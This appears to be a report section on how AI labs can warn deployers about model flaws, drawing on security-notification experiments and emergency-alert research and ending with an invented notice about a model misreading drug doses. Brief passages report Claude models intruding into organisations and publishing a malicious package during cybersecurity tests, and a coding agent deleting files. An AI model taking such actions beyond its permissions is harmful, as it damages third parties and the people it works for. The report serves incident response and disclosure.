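Suppose a lab emails its notices to the address on each deployer's account. At a start-up, that address may belong to the founder, who reads everything sent to it. At a bigger company, it may belong to an engineer who left last year, or to the accounts department, which files the message with the lab's invoices. It may also be an inbox shared by eight people, each of whom thinks someone else is watching it. A spam filter may catch the message, and whoever does read it may have no authority to change the product.

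No lab seems to have published figures on how many of its notices get lost in these ways. The evidence is better for website owners and network operators, because security researchers have sent them thousands of warnings and then checked who repaired the flaw.

### How many recipients fix the flaw

Zakir Durumeric and colleagues ran an early notification experiment in April 2014, three weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory. They scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and used WHOIS, the public records of who holds a domain name or a block of internet addresses, to find 4,648 contacts responsible for about 213,000 of them. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Within a day of the first emails, 20.6% of the notified contacts had started patching,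 compared with 10.8% of those not yet notified. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The second half caught up after it was emailed, so the experiment can't show how many operators would never have patched without an email.

Frank Li and colleagues (2016) found lower repair rates for less famous flaws. They emailed operators of industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and operators whose firewalls protected one type of internet address but not another. After two weeks, about three times as many contacts had repaired at least one industrial system in the group that got a detailed email as in the group that got none. For the firewalls, it was 2.4 times as many. Even in the most successful group, no more than 18% of contacts had repaired anything. Most of the extra repairs came within days, and a second email, sent a month later to contacts who had done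 nothing, made no difference.

In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested whether emailing website owners about two flaws in February 2017 got the flaws fixed. Some sites had left a Git repository, the full history of a project's code, open to the public. Others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for building websites. The researchers emailed the owners of about 20,600 domains, did not email the owners of another 3,934, and checked every site daily for six weeks. About 24% of the notified Git sites fixed the flaw, compared with 13% of the others. For WordPress sites, the figures were 17% and 14%. The emails produced one extra repair for every nine Git sites notified and one for every 43 WordPress sites.

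Max Maass and colleagues got far better results in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020). They contacted the owners of German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for tracking visitors, in a way that broke data protection rules. They varied whether the notice came by letter or email, who signed it and how it described the problem. Of the owners notified, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those who got no notice. A letter from legal researchers about compliance with the law had a 76.3% success rate, while an email from computer scientists about privacy had 33.9%. Because those two notices also differed in who signed them and how they described the problem, the gap doesn't show how much better letters work than emails. The letters were also unusually likely to arrive, because German law requires business websites to publish a postal address.

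| Flaw | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |
| Public Git repositories, after six weeks | 24% | 13% |
| Outdated WordPress, after six weeks | 17% | 14% |
| Unlawful use of Google Analytics | 56.6% | 9.2% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The Heartbleed figures, for example, count a contact as soon as it had patched a single server, even if it ran hundreds.

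Government agencies have advantages that researchers lack. Since January 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has run a Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot to find internet-connected devices with flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. Regional staff then phone or email the owner. If CISA can't work out who owns a device, it can subpoena the internet provider. CISA sent 1,754 notices in 2023 and reported that in 852 cases (49%) the owner had patched the device, protected it in some other way or taken it offline. But the pilot had no comparison group. More than a quarter of the Heartbleed operators started patching within eight days without any notice, so some of those owners would probably have acted anyway.

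### Where the messages go missing

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), an earlier experiment by Ben Stock's group, shows that most warnings can fail before anyone reads them. Of 35,832 reports the researchers sent about vulnerable websites, only 2,064, or 5.8%, reached someone. When the owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%.

In the 2017 experiment, Stock's group could track some of its emails further because they contained a link to a full report and a picture that loaded from the researchers' server when someone opened the message.

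| Stage | Git sites | WordPress sites |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 1,548 | 2,370 |
| Opened an email | 490 | 642 |
| Then opened the full report | 129 | 96 |
| Then fixed the flaw | 96 | 32 |

The true number who opened the email is higher, because some email programs don't load pictures. Some owners also fixed the flaw without opening the report, as happened at 87 of the Git sites after someone had opened the email. Still, at least two thirds of the notified sites gave no sign that anyone had seen the message. By comparison, the invented example earlier in this report looks optimistic, since 80% of deployers received the lab's warning.

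Bad addresses were one cause. The researchers wrote to standard addresses, such as security@ and info@, and to the contact in the WHOIS record. In the first round, 85% of messages to security@ addresses and 62% of those to info@ addresses bounced. For more than one in eight domains, every message bounced. Stock's group had reported a similar pattern in a 2016 paper. *Errata Slip*, a correction to that paper by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, puts the gain in the fix rate over unnotified sites at 13.8% for WHOIS contacts and 7.7% for standard addresses. WHOIS has become less useful since 2018, when European privacy law led domain registrars to hide most personal details.

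Spam filters were another obstacle. At domains that used Google's mail servers, only 10.2% of the tracked messages showed signs of being opened, compared with 44.6% at Microsoft's and 37.4% elsewhere. Google handled 31% of the first-round messages that didn't bounce, so its filter may have hidden the warning from a large share of the people who needed it.

A lab shouldn't judge its notices by how many customers write back, because some recipients act without replying. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports about 300 grateful replies to 111,951 emails about faulty SPF records, which list the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. More than three quarters of the Heartbleed contacts never replied, but 59% of those who didn't reply had patched at least one server within three weeks.

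A message can also reach the right organisation without reaching anyone who can act. Months after the 2017 campaign, the researchers wrote to 360 WordPress owners whose sites were still vulnerable although someone had opened the report. Only 15 replied, and three of those didn't know about the earlier message, which the researchers put down to large teams and staff turnover. Some of the Heartbleed operators said they didn't control the servers, which belonged to their customers. In the survey Stock and colleagues sent after their campaign, 53% of respondents had just one person dealing with their website's security. If that person is away, a notice may have to wait until they return.

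A lab starts with an easier task than these researchers did. Its deployers have accounts, expect email from it and gave it an address that worked at least once. But that address is often the one used for billing. AWS lets customers name separate contacts for billing, operations and security, and a lab could require a security contact before it lets an organisation use a model in a product. Every few months, it could send that contact a test message asking the recipient to click a button. If nobody clicks, the lab learns that the address is dead before it has to send an urgent warning.

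Phoning is worth the time for the biggest deployers. Stock's group tried contacting 364 sites that had not reacted to emails in other ways, including calls, letters, web forms and social media. This took about 60 hours, or ten minutes a site. Calls got 25% of the Git owners and 11.5% of the WordPress owners to open the report. Another email, even to a hand-picked address, got none of them to open it. Letters worked about as well as calls for Git owners, although the post office returned 18 of the 67 sent. The researchers concluded that these methods took too much effort for a large campaign. But at ten minutes each, contacting a lab's 200 most important deployers would take about 33 hours of staff time, or one afternoon for ten people.

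A sender can also write to people by name when the group is small. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compiled a list of 129 shipping companies, ports and similar organisations, mostly from trade bodies' membership lists, and sent reports to identified contacts. A lab could use the membership lists of hospital or banking associations to find deployers who access its model through a reseller.

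### When someone else holds the customer list

Li and colleagues compared three ways of warning operators: emailing them directly, telling the national computer emergency team (CERT) in their country, and asking the US team to pass the information to its counterparts abroad. Two days later, 9.8% of the operators with firewall errors who had received a detailed email had repaired something, compared with 3.1% when the researchers told the national team and 1.4% when they went through the US team. Operators who depended on the US team did no better than those who got no warning. One national team said that nothing from the US had ever reached it.

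A relay can do better than this. In the 2016 website experiment, the corrected gains were 11.0% through trusted third parties and 10.7% through hosting companies, slightly below the 13.8% for writing to the owner. Scale may explain some of the difference. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) concludes that large campaigns send national teams more than they can handle, and that email still has the widest coverage despite its faults. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared servers, found that many don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems, partly because they have so many customers. It suggests that researchers build a shared database of contacts.

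News of the autumn 2026 breach at Fireworks AI passed from Fireworks to Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks to run models, and then from Notion to its own customers. The breach was a theft of data, not a flaw in a deployed model. Intruders reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October, and Notion first heard about it nine days later. Fireworks announced the breach to its more than 10,000 customers on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Notion wrote to its affected customers the same day, 16 days after the break-in.

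Those customers were workspace owners, usually one or a few people at each organisation, but the stolen chats could belong to anyone who worked there. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that owners had to find the affected members on a review page, which opened in a desktop browser but not in the phone app. Owners who had verified their organisation's web domain could download the chats themselves. Other owners could send members a link to see their own data. Commenters on the forum Hacker News said that Notion hadn't notified members automatically, so a member might hear nothing until the owner told them.

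Notion published a help page telling readers that their workspace was unaffected if neither they nor its owner had heard from the company. This was accurate but hard for members to use. A member who had heard nothing still had to ask the owner, and an owner who had missed the email would have wrongly reassured them. Members needed the notice because they knew what they had typed. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into a chat, and by 17 November it had reported exposed keys for other companies' services, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026). If Notion had written to members directly, they would not have had to rely on the owner to pass on the notice, though some employers prefer to tell their own staff.

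Notion worked out whom to warn, although most of the stolen chats had no label showing which workspace they came from. It presumably matched them against its own records. A lab that has agreed not to store a deployer's prompts and answers couldn't do this after finding a flaw in its model. It might know that the deployer had used the affected version, but not which answers were wrong or who had read them.

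### When there is no customer list

Sometimes a lab has to warn strangers, as Anthropic did in July 2026 with three organisations that Claude models had broken into during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the usual safeguards, so this wasn't a flaw in a deployed model. Anthropic identified all three cases by Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third, even though it knew exactly whom to contact and had a strong reason to get through. Three cases are too few to estimate how often notices fail to reach people.

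In one of the tests, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Anthropic notified the registry's staff and the security company whose systems the model had entered. Registry staff can generally see which internet addresses downloaded a file, but not who was using them.

Open-weight models have the same problem on a much larger scale. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, can show how often people download a model. It also lets a developer "gate" a model, so that users must share a username and email address before downloading it. That gives the developer a mailing list, but an incomplete one, because anyone who has the files can pass them on. A company's address may also belong to the researcher who first tried the model rather than the team that later put it into a product.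 Gating also deters people, so a developer that wants its model to spread has a reason not to use it. If a model is ungated, the developer can put a warning on the download page, tell the companies known to host copies, and hope that the press reports the flaw.

### Alerts that need no addresses

Phone emergency alerts don't require a contact list. Many countries send them by cell broadcast, in which the authorities choose an area and the phone masts there transmit the message to every compatible phone in range. Nobody has to sign up, so visitors get the same alert as residents, and the sender doesn't learn who received it.

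These alerts reach far more people than any of the emails did. The government estimated that about 80% of compatible phones received the message in Britain's first national test, on 23 April 2023, though many customers of one network, Three, got nothing. In the Netherlands, surveys after test messages have found that the messages reached about nine in ten people aged 12 or over. The British figure is a share of phones, while the Dutch figure is a share of people, some of whom may have seen the message on someone else's screen.

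The alerts miss people whose phone is off, in flight mode, too old or out of range. They also miss people who have switched the alerts off. Before the British test, charities advised victims of domestic abuse to do this if they were hiding a phone from their abuser. If the sender chooses the wrong area, as Los Angeles County did in January 2025, the alerts can also reach millions of people they aren't meant for.

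When a lab hosts a model, it could attach a notice to its response to each request. Every request to a pinned version shows that someone is using that version now, so the notice would reach the software of every active deployer, including those whose email addresses no longer work. The lab could also attach the notice only to certain requests, such as those that give the model permission to delete files. Web standards already include two labels for a similar purpose, which a service can add to its responses. Deprecation shows that the service is being phased out, and Sunset shows when it will stop.

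However, software receives these responses, and people rarely look at them. Web responses used to have a general-purpose Warning label, but Roy Fielding, Mark Nottingham and Julian Reschke retired it in *HTTP Caching* (2022) because it was "not widely generated or surfaced to users". A gateway between the deployer and the lab may also drop a label it doesn't recognise. Anthropic's Python library makes some notices harder to miss by printing a warning when a program calls a model due for retirement. But the list of such models comes with the library, so a deployer that doesn't update its copy won't see warnings about models added to the list later.

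People read the developer console, the website where a deployer manages its account. Google has a similar console for website owners. Frank Li and Google researchers studied 760,935 incidents between July 2014 and June 2015 in which attackers had hijacked websites. By the end of the study, 43.4% of the sites were clean again when Google had only put a warning next to them in its search results, compared with more than 75% when it could also message the owner directly. The owners it could message had mostly registered with the console, so they were probably more attentive to begin with. A deployer whose product runs smoothly may not open the lab's console for months, so a notice there works best alongside an email that sends people to it.

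Using several channels helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an email reaches 60% of deployers, a console notice 40% and a label in the response 30%. If each channel missed people independently, 1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7), or about 83%, would hear through at least one. The real figure would be lower, because a company that neglects its inbox probably neglects its console as well. The lab can find out who is left by asking deployers to acknowledge the notice in the console, then phoning those that haven't. (If they have heard and still do nothing, the lab has a different problem, which a later section covers.)

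For end users, the nearest thing to a phone alert is a message in the app. A lab can show one in its own app to exactly the people who used the affected feature, and they will see it the next time they open the app. It can't do this in a deployer's product. Having the model include the warning in its answers there would be a bad idea, because many products expect a fixed format and would break, and a person who asked for a recipe and got a safety notice couldn't tell whether it was genuine.

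These ways of sending notice don't work for downloaded weights, which send nothing back to the lab. A program that runs models could check a public list of known flaws each time it starts, much as a browser checks for updates, but this wouldn't reach people who run models offline so that nothing leaves their network.

### Notices that software can read

Large companies have software that collects advisories, compares them with a list of what the company uses, and opens a task for the right team, so no one has to read every advisory. The software relies on three kinds of record.

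CVE identifiers, like the two that leaked before the PHP release, let people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard format for advisories, with separate fields for the affected products and versions, the severity and the remedy. Vendors publish the files at predictable web addresses where programs can fetch them. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) record lists a product's status for a particular vulnerability as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A deployer could use one to tell its customers that its product contains the flawed component but never uses the flawed part, which would save them from checking.

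These records are useful only to a company that knows what it is running. A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. The two main formats have added AI models, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. An inventory can record which model a product uses, where the model came from and which data its developers trained it on.

Together, they would remove several of the weak points described above. For example, a lab would publish a CSAF file on a flaw in version 2 of its model. Within hours, a deployer's software would fetch the file, find version 2 in one product's inventory and open an urgent task for the team on call. No one would have to watch the billing inbox. The deployer would then publish a VEX record, which its customers' software would fetch in the same way.

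For most model flaws, the process stops at the first step because the flaw has no identifier. OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to security flaws in software that it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves. Its policy excludes jailbreaks, false answers and other model behaviour, and generally excludes misconfigurations and flaws on OpenAI's own servers. This is partly reasonable, because the CVE system grew up around software that users install, and a prompt that gets past a filter for an afternoon doesn't need a permanent number. But the policy also seems to exclude the Codex file deletions, which came from the model's behaviour under a risky setting. Users had to change that setting, and their employers' security software had no identifier to look for.

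Version names can also make it hard to tell which model a deployer used. A program can fingerprint a downloaded model's files, so an inventory can identify the exact copy, though fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. A hosted model has only the name that the lab gives it, and cloud providers may use other names for the same model. Some names refer to a fixed version, while others always lead to the newest one, so an inventory that lists the name may not show which model produced last month's answers. A developer who builds an inventory by scanning code can easily miss a model, because calling one may take only a line in a settings file.

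VEX's four answers also fit model behaviour poorly. An outdated copy of PHP either contains the faulty code or it doesn't. But the same version of a coding agent that occasionally deletes the wrong folder may be dangerous in one product and harmless in another, depending on its permissions and the deployer's instructions. An advisory would have to describe those conditions in a form that software can check, such as "full access on, sandbox off". No widely used inventory format has a standard way to record these settings.

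A lab could number its own model flaws now, without waiting for the CVE rules to change, because CSAF lets a publisher use its own identifier in place of a CVE number. It could then publish a CSAF file for each flaw that deployers need to act on. Many companies' scanners look only for CVE numbers and would skip these files at first, but a deployer could set its own software to fetch them from each lab whose models it uses.

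## Writing a notice that is understood and believed

A notice can reach the right engineer and still fail if the engineer can't tell what went wrong, whether it affects the company's product, or whether the email is genuine. Improving the wording takes a lab very little effort, and researchers have tested the wording of emergency alerts in some detail.

### Five things to include

Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, told the US Congress that every warning should contain five things: the source of the warning, the hazard and what it can do, its location, the time it will arrive, and guidance on how people can protect themselves. Source, hazard and guidance apply easily to model flaws, but location and time need some adapting because a flaw has no physical location and may have been doing damage for months before anyone noticed.

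| Content | Flood alert | Notice about a model flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The county emergency office | The lab, or the deployer when it writes to its own users |
| Hazard | Fast water that can sweep away a car | What the model does wrong and what damage that can cause |
| Location | The streets along the river | The affected versions, platforms, features and settings, and which ones are safe |
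| Time | When the water will arrive | The period of exposure, and the deadline for acting |
| Guidance | Leave by the north road | What to switch off, change or recheck, and how |

Officials often leave some of this out. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the alerts it studied contained all five items. This was partly because of a 90-character limit, which later rose to 360. According to FEMA, 2.9% of the 90-character alerts were complete, but still only 21.1% of the 360-character ones. An email has no such limit, but its writer can still forget the deadline. Sutton wants alerting software to prompt officials for each item, and a lab could similarly stop staff from sending a notice with an empty field.

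### What the phone-alert experiments found

In 2013 START, a US research centre that studies terrorism, tested emergency messages for the Department of Homeland Security. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes an online experiment in which 468 volunteers read a long warning about radiation. Some read a version with all five types of content, and the others read a version with one type missing.

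Omitting the guidance or the hazard had the largest effects. Without the guidance, the share of volunteers who scored above the median on understanding how to protect themselves fell from 52% to 17%, and the share who scored above the median on intended milling, or checking before acting, rose from 46% to 66%. Without the hazard, the share with a good understanding of the risk fell from 55% to 33%. Omitting the source, location or time had no comparable effect. But the volunteers knew they were in a study, so they had much less reason to wonder who sent the message than a deployer that gets an unexpected email about its model.

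Location information helped more when it showed people where they were in relation to the danger. In another START experiment, with about 200 people, some 90-character alerts came with a map. Among people whose map marked both the danger zone and their own position, 64% scored high on personalising the risk, compared with 48% of those with no map and 43% of those whose map marked only the zone. A lab can give a deployer similarly personal information by listing which of the deployer's projects called the affected version, and on which days. A notice that says "some customers on certain versions" doesn't show readers whether they are affected. The phrase "in this area" had the same problem in US phone alerts during a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. More than a quarter of the recipients START surveyed afterwards did not think the alert was meant for them.

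Alerts at that time gave their expiry time but not when the danger began, which confused people in START's focus groups. A lab makes the same mistake if it announces the date of a fix but not the date the flaw appeared, because the deployer then can't tell which stored output to recheck.

START also compared messages of different lengths in a laboratory experiment with 155 people. Each figure below is the share of readers who scored above the median.

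| Message | Understanding | Personalising | Intended milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alert, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Rewritten alert, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message, at roughly 230 words, did far better than the others. Bean and colleagues think this was because people needed room for detailed instructions, not because that exact length was special. One short version saved space by cutting "take shelter" to "shelter" right after "Denver PD", and some readers thought they should look for a shelter run by the Denver police. Emergency managers in the focus groups still preferred 140 characters, because they thought people wouldn't read more.

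A later test found weaker support for longer messages. In *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018) showed 401 people, mostly Californians, one of four tsunami warnings: an official message, a clearer rewrite of it, a single 140-character message, or the rewrite split into eleven short messages. On a six-point scale, understanding averaged 4.95 for the rewrite and 4.27 for the single short message. People also found it easier to decide what to do after reading the rewrite. But which message they read made no significant difference to whether they intended to act before confirming the warning. The mobile-phone study by Wood, Mileti and colleagues did find that people were less inclined to seek confirmation before acting when they read longer messages. Overall, a fuller notice probably helps people understand and decide what to do, but it may not make them act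 sooner.

All of these experiments measured what people thought or intended. Kim, Martel and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, watched what people did when they received alerts during simulations of a shooting and an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five took protective action immediately. People in the tsunami experiment had mostly expected to act before checking. The difference suggests that people overestimate how readily they will act, although the two studies involved different hazards and participants.

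START's survey after the Boulder flood also covered behaviour, as people remembered it. Those who had received more information about when to expect the flood began avoiding flood areas sooner. People who had received a message with a link began after an average of 112 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for those who had not. The links were not assigned at random, so the people who received them may have been more alert to begin with.

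For a lab, this favours an email of a few hundred words, with a link to technical details, over a one-line alert. The subject line still has to make sense by itself on a locked phone. START's results on the order of contents were weak, but they suggest that a very short message should give the source first and the instruction second. A long message should describe the hazard before giving the instruction, because people were confused when they read several paragraphs of advice without knowing what had happened.

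### Writing the sentences in advance

An official who has ten minutes to write an alert often falls back on jargon. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) is a collection of ready-made sentences meant to prevent this. It covers 48 hazards and includes 112 statements about protective action. The writer picks the sentences that apply and fills in the source, place and time.

*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared messages built from the Lexicon with complete and incomplete ordinary alerts about blackouts, police incidents, infectious diseases, heavy snow and chemical releases. Readers understood the Lexicon messages better, believed them more and felt more confident that they could protect themselves. This was true even when the ordinary alerts were complete, so wording seems to matter as well as completeness.

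Sutton (2025), in *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, adds that the experiment had 973 participants from New York City, and that a repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the Lexicon. But in the New York experiment, the three kinds of message did not differ in how far people felt the threat applied to them, how easily they decided what to do or how much more information they wanted. The experiment also did not measure what anyone did in a real emergency.

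A lab could write its own lexicon for the five kinds of flaw in the first section. For an agent that exceeds its permissions, one sentence might be "Remove the agent's permission to delete files in [system]". Staff could test each sentence on a few customers and translate it long before they need it. They could also remove words that only insiders understand. Sutton told Congress about a study in which many people couldn't tell an "evacuation warning", which means prepare to leave, from an "evacuation order", which means leave now. A deployer could similarly confuse a "deprecated" model, which still works, with a "retired" one, which doesn't.

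Idioms and abbreviations also confuse some readers. *At-a-Glance Guide for Creating Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEAs)* (2015) advises US officials to avoid "take cover" because it confuses some deaf people whose first language is American Sign Language. "Roll back" and "rotate your keys" may also confuse a developer reading in a second language. One mother in START's focus groups said the abbreviation "US DHS" (Department of Homeland Security) reminded her of the labels on meat.

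### Frightening words and clear instructions

A lab that wants a quick response might write "CRITICAL" in the subject line, much as forecasters call a storm "life threatening". Intense words can get attention, but frightened readers still need to know what to do.

Adding instructions to a warning can make people much more confident that they know what to do. In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood showed 273 students either a warning that the US National Weather Service posts automatically on Twitter or a version with added advice, such as moving to an interior room on the lowest floor. The advice appeared in the text, the picture or both. On a five-point scale, students' confidence that they knew what to do and could do it averaged 3.10 with the original and between 4.05 and 4.28 with the advice. Their belief that the actions would keep them safe rose by a similar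 amount. Their belief in the threat hardly changed, but it was already 4.36 with the original.

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in their work on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones urged Yale students to get a tetanus injection. A more frightening booklet made students keener on the injection but didn't send more of them to the clinic. Giving students a campus map and asking them to plan when to go raised the share who got the injection from 3% to about 28%. Each group had only about 30 students, but this is one of the few experiments on wording that measured behaviour.

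Later reviews mostly agree that fear works best alongside good advice, but they disagree about what happens without it. Kim Witte and Mike Allen, in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), found that strong fear appeals with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, in *Threatening Communication* (2013), found that a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled results from more than 27,000 people and was more favourable to fear appeals. It found that they worked better with advice, but it found no conditions in which they backfired.

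Most of this research is about health, where people have weeks to act. In the Boulder survey, people's fear was unrelated to how soon they avoided flood areas. A lab therefore has little to gain by adding alarming words to an accurate account of the damage. Adding alarm to an ambiguous instruction, as in "CRITICAL: review your agent settings", is probably the worst combination.

### Saying what is still unknown

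Labs often have to warn people before they know how many are affected. Data breach notices are a poor model for such warnings. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (2019), by Yixin Zou and colleagues, analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers. By standard readability measures, 97% of them were difficult or fairly difficult to read. Many companies used words such as "may" and "might" in ways that played down or obscured the chance that the reader was affected. They also tended to put advice into long paragraphs, and said little about how urgent each action was, how well it worked or which to do first.

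The team analysed only the notices, so the study doesn't show how many people failed to act because of the wording. Still, someone who is told they "may" be affected, and then has to search for the advice, has an easy excuse to do nothing.

Telling deployers that they "may" be affected is honest when a company doesn't know, but companies also say it when they do know. If a lab's records show that a deployer used the affected version, the notice should state that as a fact. "We have no evidence of misuse" is also ambiguous, because a company could write it after a thorough search or no search at all. A lab can instead write that it searched its logs from 1 March onwards and found no misuse, but that it can't search accounts whose prompts it doesn't store.

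Stating uncertainty in numbers also helps. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in words reduced it more. "Between 200 and 900 accounts" is therefore probably better than "a limited number of accounts", and certainly more useful.

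Mileti and Peek advise officials to sound certain even when the outcome is uncertain. A lab can apply this to its instructions and still be open about what it doesn't know: "Remove the agent's access to your email now. We don't yet know whether anyone has exploited this flaw, and we'll tell you what we have found by 17:00 tomorrow." If the lab also sounded certain about the facts, it would be claiming knowledge it lacks, and readers would remember if it turned out to be wrong. The instruction comes first so that a reader who stops after one sentence still knows what to do. The promised update also gives people less reason to keep checking their inbox.

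### Believing a lab about its own flaw

A lab may play down a flaw for commercial reasons, because it fears lawsuits, or because its engineers believe the flaw is minor. Readers of the notice can't easily tell an honest reassurance from a self-serving one, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

A candid notice may help the sender as well as the reader. Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, tested alerts about a wildfire, a dam failure and a civil disturbance on 579 residents of Sacramento. When an alert named the hazard and described its signs, people understood it better and thought more highly of the organisation that sent it. The benefit to the sender's reputation may not carry over to an AI lab, because the lab built the flawed model, whereas a public agency doesn't cause the wildfire it warns about.

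In an experiment closer to the lab's position, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered an organisation more credible if it revealed its own bad news than if someone else revealed it first (*Stealing Thunder*, 2005). But people who found the organisation credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. This is good for a lab's reputation but could be bad for its customers, who may trust the lab and underestimate the flaw. A lab that is first to reveal a flaw therefore needs to be especially plain about what the flaw can do.

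An outsider's confirmation can settle some of the doubt, provided the outsider has tested something. Katie Moussouris's opinion of the Fable 5 jailbreak was useful because Moussouris had read Amazon's report. A supportive quotation from a well-known professor who hadn't seen the evidence would add very little. The most useful outsider reproduces the flaw, checks that the fix works and discloses any payment from the lab. The person who found the flaw is often the obvious choice, but a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to discuss it. The lab can waive that part of the agreement when it publishes the notice.

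START's results fit Mileti and Peek's point that no single source is credible to everyone. When START showed a radiation warning to people in Denver, some trusted the local police because they were familiar, while others asked what the police could know about radiation. In the Boulder survey, local agencies scored only slightly higher for believability (5.61 out of 6) than national agencies (5.53) or relatives, friends and colleagues (5.38). A deployer might trust its cloud provider because the two deal with each other every week, and an independent testing group because the group knows about models. A lab can name both in its notice if both have checked the flaw.

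### Telling a real notice from a fake

Urgent warnings look a lot like phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Both arrive unexpectedly, describe a danger and press the reader to act at once. Almost everyone in START's focus groups wanted alerts to include a link, but some worried that the link would lead to a virus.

An unfamiliar web address can confuse even a company's own staff. After the credit-reporting company Equifax announced a huge data breach in 2017, it set up a help site under a new web address. The software engineer Nick Sweeting put a copy of the site at an address with the same words in a different order, to show how easily a criminal could imitate it. Equifax's Twitter account then sent customers to Sweeting's copy.

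A lab can make its notices easier to check by publishing each one in the developer console under its own number. It can then email that number to deployers and ask them to sign in as usual and look for the notice. A forger can copy the email, but can't put a fake notice in the console without breaking into the lab's systems or the deployer's account. The lab should also never ask for a password or an API key in a notice, and should tell customers this before there is an emergency. If the lab phones a deployer, the caller can offer to let the deployer call back on the phone number listed in the console.

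Technical checks help too, but they don't replace the console. Email systems can check that a message came from the domain it claims, but this doesn't protect against a domain that differs from the lab's by one letter. The machine-readable CSAF advisories can carry a digital signature, which a deployer's software can check automatically. US regulators face the same problem with broadcast alerts. Federal Register's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) sets out the Federal Communications Commission's view that better security at radio and television stations is necessary but won't stop foreign adversaries from originating false alerts. The commission is therefore looking at ways to authenticate the messages.

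A fake notice about an open-weight model could do more damage than a stolen password, because an attacker could announce a real flaw and offer a "repaired" model that contains a hidden one. When the developer releases a repaired model, it should publish the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, on its own website so that people can check their download against it.

### One flaw, three notices

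Suppose a lab called Larkfield makes a model called Tern 4. One version sometimes drops the decimal comma that many countries use, so it reads "2,5 mg" in a PDF as "25 mg". Larkfield has released a corrected version, but some deployers have pinned the old one. Among them is the company behind Dosebook, an app that reads patients' prescriptions and reminds them to take their medicine. Larkfield's first draft looks like this:

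> **Subject: An update on our commitment to quality**
>
> At Larkfield, accuracy is our highest priority. We recently became aware of an issue that may have affected the processing of certain numerical content in a limited number of documents under some locale configurations. We have no evidence that this issue has caused harm. Our engineers acted swiftly, and a mitigation is available in current snapshots. Out of an abundance of caution, customers may wish to review their integrations and consider migrating where appropriate. To find out whether you are affected, click here and sign in. We apologise for any inconvenience.

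Nothing in the draft is false, but Dosebook's engineers would probably file it. A better notice for deployers would be:

> **Subject: Larkfield: turn off PDF uploads in Dosebook today. Tern 4 is misreading doses**
>
> Version tern-4-0310 of our model sometimes drops the decimal comma from numbers in PDFs. It can read "2,5 mg" as "25 mg", so a patient could take ten times the right dose.
>
> Your project Dosebook sent PDFs to this version on 41 days between 10 March and 6 July. The flaw does not affect typed text or version tern-4-0702.
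>
> 1. **Today**, turn off PDF uploads. Adding an instruction to your prompt does not fix the flaw.
> 2. **Today**, send the attached notice to everyone who uploaded a PDF between those dates.
> 3. **By 18:00 UTC on 9 July**, change the model name to tern-4-0702, test it and turn uploads back on. We will switch off tern-4-0310 then.
> 4. **By 16 July**, check every stored number from those PDFs against the original, starting with doses.
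>
> In our tests, the old version misread between 1 and 3 of every 100 numbers with a decimal comma. We don't know which of your PDFs it misread. Orrin Testing, an outside company we paid, reproduced the flaw and did not find it in tern-4-0702.
>
> To confirm that this notice is genuine, sign in to your Larkfield console as you normally do and look for notice 014. We will never ask for your password or API key. We will post an update there at 17:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have nothing new.

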